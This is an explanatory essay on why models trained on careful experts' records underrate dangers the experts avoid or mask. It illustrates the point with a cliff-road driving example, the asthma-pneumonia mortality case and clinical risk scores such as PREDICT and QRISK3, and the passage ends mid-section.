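# Why models trained on careful experts misjudge the situations experts avoid

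## How careful behaviour distorts what a model learns

Many machine-learning systems learn from records of skilled people at work, such as doctors' charts, judges' rulings, the steering of good drivers, and the games of strong chess players. This is safer than learning by trial and error, and it works well for most of what skilled people do, but it works badly for dangerous situations. Competent people avoid most of these situations and cope with the rest, so their records contain few disasters. A model that learns from those records may have no basis for judging a dangerous situation, or may rate it as safe.

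A driver commutes along a cliff road in winter, and a recorder in the car logs position, speed, steering, weather and whether the car arrived. After ten weeks the log holds fifty trips and no falls. An engineer then trains a model on the log, perhaps to drive the car or to warn other drivers about dangerous stretches. But the log is as consistent with a harmless edge as it is with a deadly edge and a good driver. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) notes that human experts tend to demonstrate only successes, so their demonstrations leave out the unwanted situations.

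### States, policies and values

A *state* is the situation at one moment as recorded in the data, which here means the car's position, its speed and the weather. An *action* is what the driver does in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The *expert policy*, or behaviour policy, is the usually unwritten rule by which the people in the training data chose their actions.

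A *reward model* scores how good a state, an action or an output is. For language models, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the most common kind is trained on people's choices between texts and predicts how likely a text is to be the preferred one. A *value model* predicts the total future reward from a state, which depends on who acts from then on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows this dependence in the notation V^π(s), the expected total reward from starting in state s and following policy π. For example, a car two feet from the edge has a different value depending on whether a rally driver or a learner is driving.

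An *imitation policy* is a model trained to choose the action the expert chose in the same situation. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats this as ordinary classification, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain what the expert did. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. It can also learn from bad drivers' logs, because the record includes rewards as well as actions.

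*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions the model will have to judge. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, which divides the probability that a policy reaches a given state and action by the frequency of that pair in the data. The data cover the policy if this ratio stays below some finite number for every pair. Statisticians have a corresponding requirement, called *positivity* or overlap, that every kind of case must have had some chance of receiving the decision in question.

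### Three errors

*Missing data error* arises when the expert never entered the state or never took the action, so the data don't determine the model's estimate. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, explain that the expert's behaviour in states it never visits could be anything without changing its performance, so neither its policy nor its value function is uniquely defined there. A neural network will still output a value for those states. If the expert is a driver who always stayed on the road, the value for the bottom of a nearby ravine depends on how the network extrapolates, and the nearest data come from stretches of road where every trip went fine.

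*Masking by care* is different, because the state does appear in the data but looks safe because the expert's skill or treatment made it end well. Suppose the road has an icy bend, and the driver nearly always takes it at a crawl. A model that predicts arrival from position and weather will rate the bend about as safe as the car park. The same effect led a model trained on hospital records to treat asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia. Such a prediction is accurate as an estimate of *risk under current care*, the chance of a bad outcome when people get the treatment they got in the data. It misleads when somebody reads it as *untreated risk*, the chance of a bad outcome without the usual treatment or precaution. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) points out that a standard risk tool estimates risk under current care,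 and so understates the untreated risk of cases that responded well to treatment.

*Selection on unrecorded knowledge* occurs when experts take a risk only if they know it is safe, and the data doesn't record how they know. Suppose the driver sometimes overtakes on a blind curve, but only after looking through a gap in the trees just before it and seeing that the road ahead is empty. The recorder has no camera, so the log shows a reckless-looking manoeuvre that always succeeds. Similarly, a database of chess games records a master's queen sacrifice but not the calculation that showed it would win.

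Masking by care and selection on unrecorded knowledge are easy to confuse because both make a dangerous thing look harmless. On the icy bend, the driver kept the car safe by going slowly, and the log records the speed. The car was safe on the blind curve because of a fact about the road that the log doesn't record.

More data of the same kind would not reduce any of these errors. Ten more years of this driver's records would add thousands of slow crossings of the icy bend and hundreds of cases of overtaking on a clear road, which would reinforce the model's wrong estimates. Correcting each error requires a different kind of additional information.

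Correcting missing data error requires information from outside the expert's record, such as a simulator, a crash test, another driver's accident, or a person's opinion of a fall that never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes using people's opinions. A program composes hypothetical behaviour, and a user labels it good, unsafe or neutral. Where no such evidence exists, a designer can use *pessimism*, which means lowering the model's estimate for states or actions that the data cover poorly. Luo and colleagues argue that a state close to the expert's path but never on it is probably worse than the path, because otherwise the expert would have gone there. That is a reasonable guess about a driver who knows the road, but it doesn't tell the designer how much worse the state is. *Recovery data*, which are examples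 that start from a mistake or a dangerous state and show how to get out of it, supply some of the missing information, but only about states from which recovery is possible. Luo and colleagues explicitly say that their method can't handle a robot that has fallen off a cliff.

Correcting for masking by care requires a record of the care given and some cases that went without it. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) set out the standard conditions under which a model fitted only to untreated cases correctly estimates untreated risk. One is overlap, which means that every kind of case sometimes goes untreated. If the driver takes the bend at normal speed on two icy mornings in a hundred, a log of fifty icy trips will contain about one normal-speed trip to learn from. Another condition is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome.

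Selection on unrecorded knowledge violates that second condition, so sorting the cases by treatment does not fix the problem. Fixing it requires either recording the missing fact, for instance with a camera on the car, or having some decisions made without regard to that fact, such as by coin toss. The need for either remedy cannot be detected from the data, since Coston and colleagues call the assumption that the record holds every relevant factor untestable.

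### What the model fits and what the user wants

Let Y be the outcome, s the state, a the action, and π_E(a | s) the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. A model that predicts Y from s alone, with plenty of data, converges on an average over the actions the expert took:

E[Y | s] = Σₐ π_E(a | s) × E[Y | s, a]

The user usually wants E[Y(a) | s] instead, the expected outcome if someone took a chosen action a in state s, regardless of what the expert would have done there. Each error corresponds to a particular way the sum can differ from this quantity.

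If the expert never takes action a in state s, then π_E(a | s) is zero, the action drops out of the sum, and there is no data to estimate E[Y | s, a]. This is missing data error for a single action. If the expert never enters state s at all, there is no data to estimate the left-hand side of the equation either.

Careful behaviour can mask a danger even if the risks recorded at each speed are correct, because the average a model learns is weighted towards careful crossings. Suppose crossing an icy bend ends in a fall 0.1% of the time at a crawl and 10% of the time at normal speed, and the driver crawls on 98 icy mornings in 100. The fitted risk is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.3%. A visitor who takes the bend at normal speed faces a risk more than thirty times as high.

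When experts choose actions using knowledge that isn't recorded, the term for the action is itself wrong, because E[Y | s, a], the expected outcome when experts chose the action, differs from E[Y(a) | s], the expected outcome if the action were taken regardless of what they knew. Suppose a car is coming the other way 30% of the time, and half of the overtakings that meet one end in a collision. Overtaking without looking then has a 15% chance of a crash, but the crash rate in the log is zero because the experts overtook only when they could see that the road was clear.

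The same gap opens, and compounds, when decisions follow one another. The value of a state under a policy is again a weighted average,

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a)

where Q^π(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a now and following π afterwards. Expert data yield V^E, the value under the expert policy. A learner needs V^π for the learner's own policy. Swapping one driver for the other changes the weights, and it changes the Q terms too, since those contain everything the driver will do later. A pupil who copies the expert's next turn of the wheel perfectly still has the rest of the road to drive as a pupil.

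An invented example shows the size of the effect. At the cliff edge, the driver either stays on course and reaches the goal, which earns 10 points, or slips and falls, which loses 100. The expert slips 1% of the time and the learner 20%.

Expert: V^E(edge) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

Learner: V^π(edge) = 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × (−100) = −12

The expert and the learner face the same road and the same rewards. Driving the edge is worthwhile for anyone who slips less than one time in eleven, but the learner slips much more often than that. If there is also an inland detour worth 5 to everybody, the expert is right to prefer the edge, which is worth 8.9 to the expert. A learner that relies on the expert's value model uses the same 8.9, so it also takes the edge and ends up on average 17 points worse off than on the detour.

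The estimate of 8.9 assumes a very long log. An expert who slips once in a hundred crossings has about a 60% chance of completing fifty without a fall, and a value model fitted to a log of fifty safe crossings values the edge at 10. With more crossings, the estimate would settle at 8.9, still almost 21 points above the learner's true value.

The problem is worse for the fallen state. The fifty-trip log contains no visit to it, so its predicted value doesn't affect the training loss, and −100, 0 and +50 all fit equally well. If the network predicts +50, a planner that steers towards high predicted value will steer over the edge. An expert who slips on 1% of crossings would eventually add some falls to the log, but each would wreck a car. The log will contain no falls if the expert never slips, or if it leaves out the cars that failed to return.

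### Why a test on held-out expert data finds nothing wrong

The usual way to test a model is to set aside part of the data, train on the rest, and measure how well the model predicts the part set aside. This is a good way to detect a model that has memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect the errors described here, because the trips set aside come from the same driver on the same road and have the same gaps.

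No held-out trip reaches the bottom of the ravine, so a model that assigns it +50 scores the same as one that assigns it −100. The held-out crossings of the icy bend were nearly all slow too, so they match the 0.3% figure. Every held-out overtaking on the blind curve went well, for the reason missing from the log.

The test can also give a worse score to the model with the right answer. On a large held-out set of the expert's crossings, a value model that puts the cliff edge at 8.9 would have an average squared error of about 120, while one that puts it at −12 would have an error of about 557, although −12 is the figure the learner needs. In their work on risk tools, Coston and colleagues similarly point out that a valid model of untreated risk will look poor against recorded outcomes, because its predictions systematically differ from what happened to the people whom treatment helped.

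An imitation policy's score measures how often it picks the expert's action in states the expert reached. Murphy notes that a policy with low error on those states may still have high error on the states it reaches when it runs, because its own earlier actions determine which states come next. For example, a car that drifts a foot to the left is already in a position that the expert's log does not include.

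*Off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from data collected under another policy, can correct for the expert's caution if the data include enough failures. A common method weights each recorded outcome by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's. At the cliff edge, the learner slips 20% of the time and the expert 1%, so each fall would count 20 times and each safe crossing about 0.81 times. With enough falls in the log, this recovers −12. The fifty-trip log has none, so the estimate is about 8.1.

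Collecting new data after deployment may not fix the problem either, if the tester still measures only predictive accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model can keep separating high-risk from low-risk patients well while decisions based on it harm some of them, because the harm makes the predictions come true. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had warned more generally of silent failures, in which a system performs badly in conditions unlike its training data but still reports high confidence.

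## Pneumonia patients whose asthma seemed to protect them

The best-known case of masking by care began as an attempt to save money. In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted a model to help emergency doctors predict which pneumonia patients would recover safely at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) put the cost of a hospital stay for pneumonia in the United States in 1994 at $7,517, compared with at most $421 for treatment at home.

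The project's first dataset covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. It included 46 findings about each patient, such as age, blood pressure, blood tests and other illnesses, and whether the patient left hospital alive. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The dataset included nobody who stayed at home, and none of the findings described treatment.

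Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, acknowledged that a model fitted to inpatients predicts death in hospital. Anyone who uses it to send people home must therefore assume that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, made the same assumption. They explained that they needed it because the ideal data would come from a trial that assigned patients to hospital or home at random, which would be unethical because it would send some very sick people home.

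One of the methods tested learned if-then rules, such as labelling patients low-risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the method also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This rule appears in neither of the two 1990s papers, so the story depends on the 2015 paper, whose first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the project.

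Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The rule that asthma lowers risk was therefore accurate under current care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have withheld that care from asthmatics.

Ambrosino and colleagues tried to avoid sending sick people home by weighting each death among patients labelled low-risk up to 80 times as heavily as a survivor labelled high-risk. With a weight of 30, their rules labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. But this penalty could not prevent the asthma error, because it applies only to recorded deaths. An asthmatic whom intensive care saved counts as a survivor, and so as evidence for the low-risk label,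 however high the penalty.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the team decided they were too risky to use on patients. The team could fix the asthma error, but worried that the networks had probably learned other patterns of the same kind, which nobody could find by inspecting the networks. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

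The team instead chose logistic regression, which gives each finding a weight, adds up the weighted findings for a patient, and converts the total into a probability. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

The accuracy lost by this choice depends on the dataset. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. On a second, smaller dataset, the best neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. That gap may be exaggerated. Cooper and colleagues (2005) found that logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.77 when trained on 1,601, a drop that may have come from how they selected its variables. On the inpatient data, the gap was only about 0.02. In the 1997 comparison by Cooper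 and colleagues, all eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other.

### How good care reverses a ranking

To see how large the error can be, suppose a hospital gives intensive care to 95% of its asthmatics with pneumonia. Their death rate is 5% with intensive care and 30% without it. The hospital gives intensive care to 40% of its other pneumonia patients, whose death rate is 5% with it and 12% without it.

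Asthmatics: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

Others: 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 12% = 9.2%

A model fitted to these deaths predicts a lower risk for asthmatics than for other patients. If the hospital sent everyone home, and going home were as dangerous as going without intensive care, 30% of the asthmatics would die and 12% of the others, reversing the order. If the hospital instead gave intensive care only to patients with a predicted risk above 8%, it would treat the other patients, whose risk of death falls by 7 percentage points with intensive care, and send home the asthmatics, whose risk would have fallen by 25.

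The model misleadingly rates asthma as protective only if more than about 83% of asthmatics get intensive care, which brings their recorded risk below 9.2%. At 80%, their recorded risk would be 10%, and the model would rate asthma as slightly dangerous. That would look reasonable to a doctor, although 10% is only a third of the untreated risk.

### A more accurate model that doctors can read

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a kind of model that is nearly as easy to read as logistic regression. It is a *generalised additive model* with pairwise interactions:

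log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each f_j is a curve for one finding, such as age, and can take any shape, whereas basic logistic regression would make it a straight line. Each f_jk is a heat map for two findings together. The training program first fits the single curves, using many small decision trees, then searches for pairs of findings that explain some of the remaining error. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave 56 graphs in all.

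To predict a patient's risk, a doctor could read one score off each graph, add the scores to the baseline and convert the total to a probability. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The program shifts every graph so that its average score over the training patients is zero, so someone can delete a graph without raising or lowering predictions overall.

The model scored an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method whose models are hard to read. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and it predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommended investigating before changing the model.

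The chest pain finding may have a different explanation. The 1997 paper lists the symptom as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that usually comes from the current illness. People with this pain could go to hospital sooner, which could help them even if the hospital treated them no differently from other patients.

### What each repair costs

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a model that has learned the asthma pattern. One is to retrain it without the asthmatics. This removes the misleading data, in which care masked the asthmatics' risk, but the new model can still misjudge them because it has no data on them. A hospital could use it safely only if doctors decided every asthmatic's case themselves.

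Another repair is to remove the asthma column but keep the patients, which leaves their good outcomes in the data. The model will then associate those outcomes with other findings common among asthmatics, such as wheezing, one of the 46. If one in ten patients in the invented hospital had asthma, and no other finding set them apart, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 8.9%, less than a third of the risk an asthmatic would face if sent home.

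A designer could also relabel every asthmatic in the training data as having died. The model would then recommend admitting asthmatics, which is the safe decision, but its output would no longer be a probability of death, because it would predict almost certain death for people whose untreated risk is 30%. The false deaths would also raise the predicted risk of other patients who wheeze. Caruana and colleagues object that this confuses care with death.

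In an additive model, a doctor can delete the asthma graph or redraw it. Deleting it after training does less damage than removing the asthma column beforehand, because the program has already fitted the other graphs with asthma accounted for. But the model then gives an asthmatic roughly the same prediction as a similar patient without asthma, about 9% in the invented hospital. To get a prediction of 30%, the doctor would have to redraw the graph to raise the asthma score from about −0.4 to about +1.4. Nothing in the inpatient records points to that number, so the doctor would have to get it from experience or other data.

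The project's second dataset covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, between 1991 and 1994, including some treated at home. It let Cooper and colleagues (2005) try a different repair, which was to redefine a bad outcome as death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient whom intensive care rescued from respiratory failure therefore no longer counted as a success. In the test set, 27 of the 79 bad outcomes were intensive-care admissions of patients who neither died nor had a severe complication. The new definition only partly fixes the problem, because an asthmatic whom doctors moved to intensive care as a precaution, before any of those conditions developed, still counted as a success.

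The best neural network recommended sending home 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of those 394 had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, also with 5 bad outcomes. It is unclear whether the network could have safely sent more patients home, because 132 of its 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how they would have done at home.

To support their assumption, they cite a controlled trial of 1,743 patients in which giving doctors a pneumonia risk model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This is better evidence than any test on old records, but an average over all the patients could hide harm to a subgroup such as asthmatics.

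### Similar curves in intensive-care records

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues measured the pneumonia effects more precisely than the 2015 paper had. After adjustment for the other recorded findings, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. They used the same records from the 1980s, so these figures don't independently confirm the earlier result.

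Lengerich and colleagues drew their new evidence from MIMIC, three datasets that span three decades of intensive care at one hospital and contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. They fitted additive models to each dataset and examined the curves for common blood tests.

Sodium is normal between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre, and the risk of death rises on both sides of that range. But in all three datasets, the risk started to fall at about 150. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145.

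High creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys. In the newest dataset, the risk peaked at moderately high levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and fell sharply beyond that. This reversal was stronger than in the previous dataset.

Lengerich and colleagues think these shapes arise because doctors often start a treatment when a test result passes a round number. They tested this in simulations where they set the risk with and without treatment at every test level, and the rule for who got treated. They tried four kinds of treatment benefit, each with doctors following a threshold strictly and then loosely. Strict adherence can produce a sudden drop in recorded risk at the threshold. With loose adherence, the drop becomes a hump because the share of patients treated rises gradually.

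They then built a statistical test for each shape. The program finds jumps by replacing a step in the fitted curve with a straight line and checking how much worse the new curve fits the recorded deaths. It finds reversals by looking for places where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. It ignores valleys, because many blood tests have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides. Repeating the fit on 100 random resamples of the patients shows which features are likely to be noise.

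In the newest dataset, Lengerich and colleagues could also compare the curves with the treatments patients received. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at about the sodium level where the risk began to fall. Their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply once creatinine passed 3, and rose sharply again once it passed 6. This supports the treatment explanation better than anything in the pneumonia data, but it is still a correlation, and Lengerich and colleagues say that proof would need prospective studies. The creatinine pattern has at least one other possible explanation, since people on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine while fairly stable, whereas a moderately high level may mean that someone's kidneys have just begun to fail.

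Lengerich and colleagues argue that any accurate model trained on these data will learn that severely high sodium is less dangerous than moderately high sodium. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needs treatment could take treatment away from the patients who benefit most.

### Was intensive care the reason?

Caruana and colleagues don't say how many of the asthmatics went to intensive care, and the 46 findings don't include intensive care admission. So evidence about their explanation has to come from other patients, many of whom had COVID-19 rather than ordinary pneumonia.

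Some of this evidence suggests that asthmatics do not go to intensive care much more often than other patients. *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011) found no significant difference in intensive-care admission among residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who fell ill between 1964 and 1983. That is close to the right period, but only 11 of the patients had asthma. In one of the larger COVID-19 studies collected in *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission*, 24.1% of asthmatics and 21.7% of other patients went to intensive care, and in some smaller studies asthmatics went less often. Even if intensive care cut everyone's risk of death by 25 percentage points, a 2.4-point gap in admissions would lower the asthmatics' death rate by only 0.6 points.

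Other evidence fits the explanation better. *COPD, but Not Asthma, Is Associated with Worse Outcomes in COVID-19*, a study of four Italian hospitals, found that asthmatics needed high-flow oxygen and mechanical ventilation more often than other patients but were no more likely to die. Extra care may have offset a higher risk of death.

However, direct admission to intensive care cannot be the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared people with severe sepsis who were all already in intensive care. Those with stable asthma still had a 35% lower adjusted hazard of death over 28 days than those without asthma. For patients having an asthma attack, the odds of dying in intensive care were about four times those of patients without asthma. A yes-or-no asthma column combines patients with stable asthma and patients having an attack.

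A rival explanation is that asthmatics seek help sooner, or that doctors admit them with milder pneumonia. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* found fewer deaths in hospital among women who had asthma as well as COPD, a chronic lung disease, and suggests that their illness may have been milder on admission. Hospital records also omit people who die before they arrive. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* compared two groups of inhaler users with severe COVID-19. The ratio of their odds of death ranged from 0.81 to 1.28, depending on what the researchers assumed about patients who never reached hospital. A bias of that size could explain much of a 20% reduction in the odds of death.

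Asthma does not look protective outside hospital. In *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, a national study, asthmatics without COPD had a 53% higher hazard of dying from respiratory disease than people without asthma. That figure also depends on how often asthmatics fall ill, so it doesn't measure how dangerous a given case of pneumonia is for them.

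Age is a weaker alternative explanation. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) found that asthmatics with pneumonia were younger than other patients, which could explain why a simple rule would rate them as safer. But the additive models already adjust for age. A review of Spanish COVID-19 studies, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, also found the association in its title among patients aged 60 and over but not among younger ones, which is hard to explain by asthmatics being younger.

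The way hospitals recorded diagnoses could also have made asthma look protective. In the pneumonia dataset, a zero in the asthma column means either that the patient had no asthma or that nobody mentioned it. If staff were less likely to write down asthma in patients who arrived close to death, those deaths would be counted among patients without asthma. Doctors may also have recorded some asthma attacks as pneumonia, which could lower the death rate among asthmatics because patients often survive even severe attacks. *Acute severe asthma requiring invasive mechanical ventilation* reports that 15% of patients on ventilators died, but only 4% died among those whose hearts had not stopped on the day they arrived. Nobody appears to have checked either possibility in the 1980s records.

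The chronic lung disease result is even less certain. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, which combined many COVID-19 studies, found higher mortality among hospital patients with COPD, the opposite of the pattern in the pneumonia records. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014) wrote in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* that the effect of chronic lung disease on pneumonia outcomes was not well established.

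Intensive care therefore plausibly explains part of the asthmatics' low risk, but the evidence does not show how much, and the right correction to the model depends on the amount. If asthmatics survived because they arrived with milder pneumonia, some of their low risk would carry over to treatment at home, and a score of zero for asthma might be about right. If they survived because of intensive care, the score should be well above zero.

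### What doctors can and cannot see in the curves

Doctors who read the graphs can notice when something they know to be harmful lowers the predicted risk. They can also find faults in the records. For example, the heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database held a zero for 91% of patients, which meant either that their heart rate was normal or that nobody had recorded it.

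Care that hides only part of a danger is much harder to notice, as in the invented hospital when 80% of the asthmatics get intensive care. Lengerich and colleagues' tests can miss it too, because they are designed to detect jumps and peaks in a risk curve. If doctors treat sicker patients more readily, the treatment can flatten the curve without making it turn down.

The baseline can also be wrong, and it has no graph to inspect. In the invented hospital, the 9.2% risk predicted for non-asthmatics is also too low for any who are sent home, because their risk without treatment is 12%. Correcting the asthma graph would not fix this error.

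Doctors also need to know what a curve should look like. Asthma stood out because everyone involved expected it to be dangerous. The age curve was harder to judge because it had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump by changing patients' activity or health insurance, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They could not tell whether either explanation was right or whether the jumps were partly noise. They also warned that adding or removing a finding and retraining the model can change the other curves, so a curve does not show what would happen if a doctor changed only the finding it describes.

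Larger models make all this harder. The same paper describes a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, far too many for a doctor to check one by one. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by their importance to the predictions. But when care hides most of a danger, the term for that danger looks unimportant, so the terms that most need a doctor's attention may be near the bottom of the list.

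## Risk scores used to decide who is treated

Doctors use risk scores to help decide who gets a drug, an operation or an intensive-care bed. Developers usually fit these scores to records in which some patients received the treatment, so the scores estimate risk under current care. A low score is therefore a poor reason to withhold the treatment, since similar patients may have done well only because they received it, as the asthmatics with pneumonia may have.

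High scores are also hard to act on. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out that a doctor who responds to a high score with more aggressive treatment is departing from current care, and the score doesn't show whether the change will help. Ideally, the doctor and patient would know the risk both with and without the treatment. Sometimes one of these is enough. For example, if the untreated risk is very low, the patient can skip the treatment however well it works.

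Developers commonly include treatment as a predictor, restrict the data to treated or untreated patients, or ignore treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues show that each approach can produce misleading numbers.

### Treatment as a predictor

If a model has an input for whether the patient takes a drug, a doctor can switch the input from yes to no and compare the two predicted risks. PREDICT, which estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, was built from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. It has such an input for blood-pressure drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) tried switching it for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120. Her predicted risk was 15% with the drugs and 11% without them, which seems to suggest that she should stop taking them.

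More likely, taking the drugs is a sign of illness. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease, and PREDICT has no input for that history. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. A confounder is anything that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

PREDICT's error runs in the opposite direction to the asthma error. Good care made asthmatics look safe, whereas blood-pressure drugs look harmful because sicker patients take them. Leaving someone untreated is the risky action, and doctors mostly took that risk with people whose unrecorded history made it fairly safe, so the 11% describes those people. The woman's blood pressure may also be 120 only because of the drugs, in which case the model is comparing her with people who have that reading without drugs.

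*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal in British records covering 4 million people. For an invented 65-year-old patient with diabetes and a blood pressure of 140, an ordinary model gave a ten-year risk of 17.68% on blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% off them. A routine check would have missed this fault, because the model's predictions differed from the recorded outcomes by only about 0.1 percentage points on average.

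Adding inputs to a risk score can make it more misleading about a treatment or habit if some of those inputs are consequences of it. A model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults gave smokers a lower risk of dying from COVID-19 than non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model also included lung diseases, which smoking causes, so part of the harm of smoking was counted under those diseases. The researchers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but policymakers at first took it as evidence that smoking was protective. France nearly excluded smokers from its policy of shielding vulnerable people.

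The choice of patients can have a similar effect. In several models fitted only to heart patients, obese patients were less likely to die than others. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so when heart patients aren't obese, their disease is more likely to have another cause. That cause may be more dangerous, and gaining weight would not remove it.

### Restricting the data to one group

A developer who wants to predict risk without treatment might fit the model only to untreated patients. With PREDICT, this would again give the 75-year-old woman a risk of around 11%, because the people not taking blood-pressure drugs are still the relatively healthy ones. The approach works with records from before the treatment existed, but these are rare, and the patients in them may differ from current patients in other ways.

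Removing everyone who starts the treatment later is also a mistake. People who stay well for years have more chances to start the drug, and so to be removed, than people who have a heart attack in the first month. The remaining data therefore make the untreated risk look too high.

Other developers build their models using only data from treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 of the studies was to help decide who should start it. This is missing data error, since the records contain no untreated patients. The models may also misjudge the risk under treatment for patients whom doctors would previously have turned down.

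### Ignoring treatment

QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers started with people who weren't taking statins but didn't account for statins they began taking later. Its predictions therefore reflect the prescribing habits of that period and can understate a patient's risk without treatment.

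Suppose a patient has an untreated risk of 11%, statins cut risk by a quarter, and 40% of similar people in the data started one soon after their records began. The fitted risk is

0.60 × 11% + 0.40 × 8.25% = 9.9%

If a clinic offers statins only to patients who score above 10%, this patient won't get them, because other patients' statin use has lowered the score below that threshold. This effect is largest for the kinds of patient doctors treated most often.

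Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT* reports a similar pattern in the United States. In a study of nearly 194,000 adults, the American Heart Association's new PREVENT equations underestimated the risk of people who did not receive statins, while the older Pooled Cohort Equations came closer. This would be expected if PREVENT's risk estimates partly reflected the benefit of statins, although people who go without statins may also differ in other ways from those who take them.

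*Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended* (Groenwold, Moons and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of handling treatment by simulating patients whose untreated risk was known. Two factors determined that risk, and a treatment halved the odds of the bad outcome. Patients needed the treatment if their untreated risk was above 10%. In simulated randomised trials, a model that ignored the treatment missed about 21% of the patients who needed it. A model fitted only to untreated patients missed about 7%, and a model that included treatment as a predictor missed about 6%.

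When treatment instead depended on the two risk factors, as it does in ordinary medical records, the model fitted to untreated patients missed more of those who needed treatment, because most untreated patients were low-risk. Including treatment as a predictor still worked well, which is why Groenwold and colleagues recommend it. But when they hid one of the two factors from the models, the model that included treatment missed more patients than the one that ignored it. PREDICT similarly lacks the history that led doctors to prescribe.

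### One patient with four different risks

Risk estimates can differ widely even when the data and predictors are the same. In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) fitted four models, each handling intensive care differently, to the records of 22,251 patients in Dutch hospitals who had tested positive for COVID-19 in 2020. They then used each model to calculate the 28-day risk for a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions.

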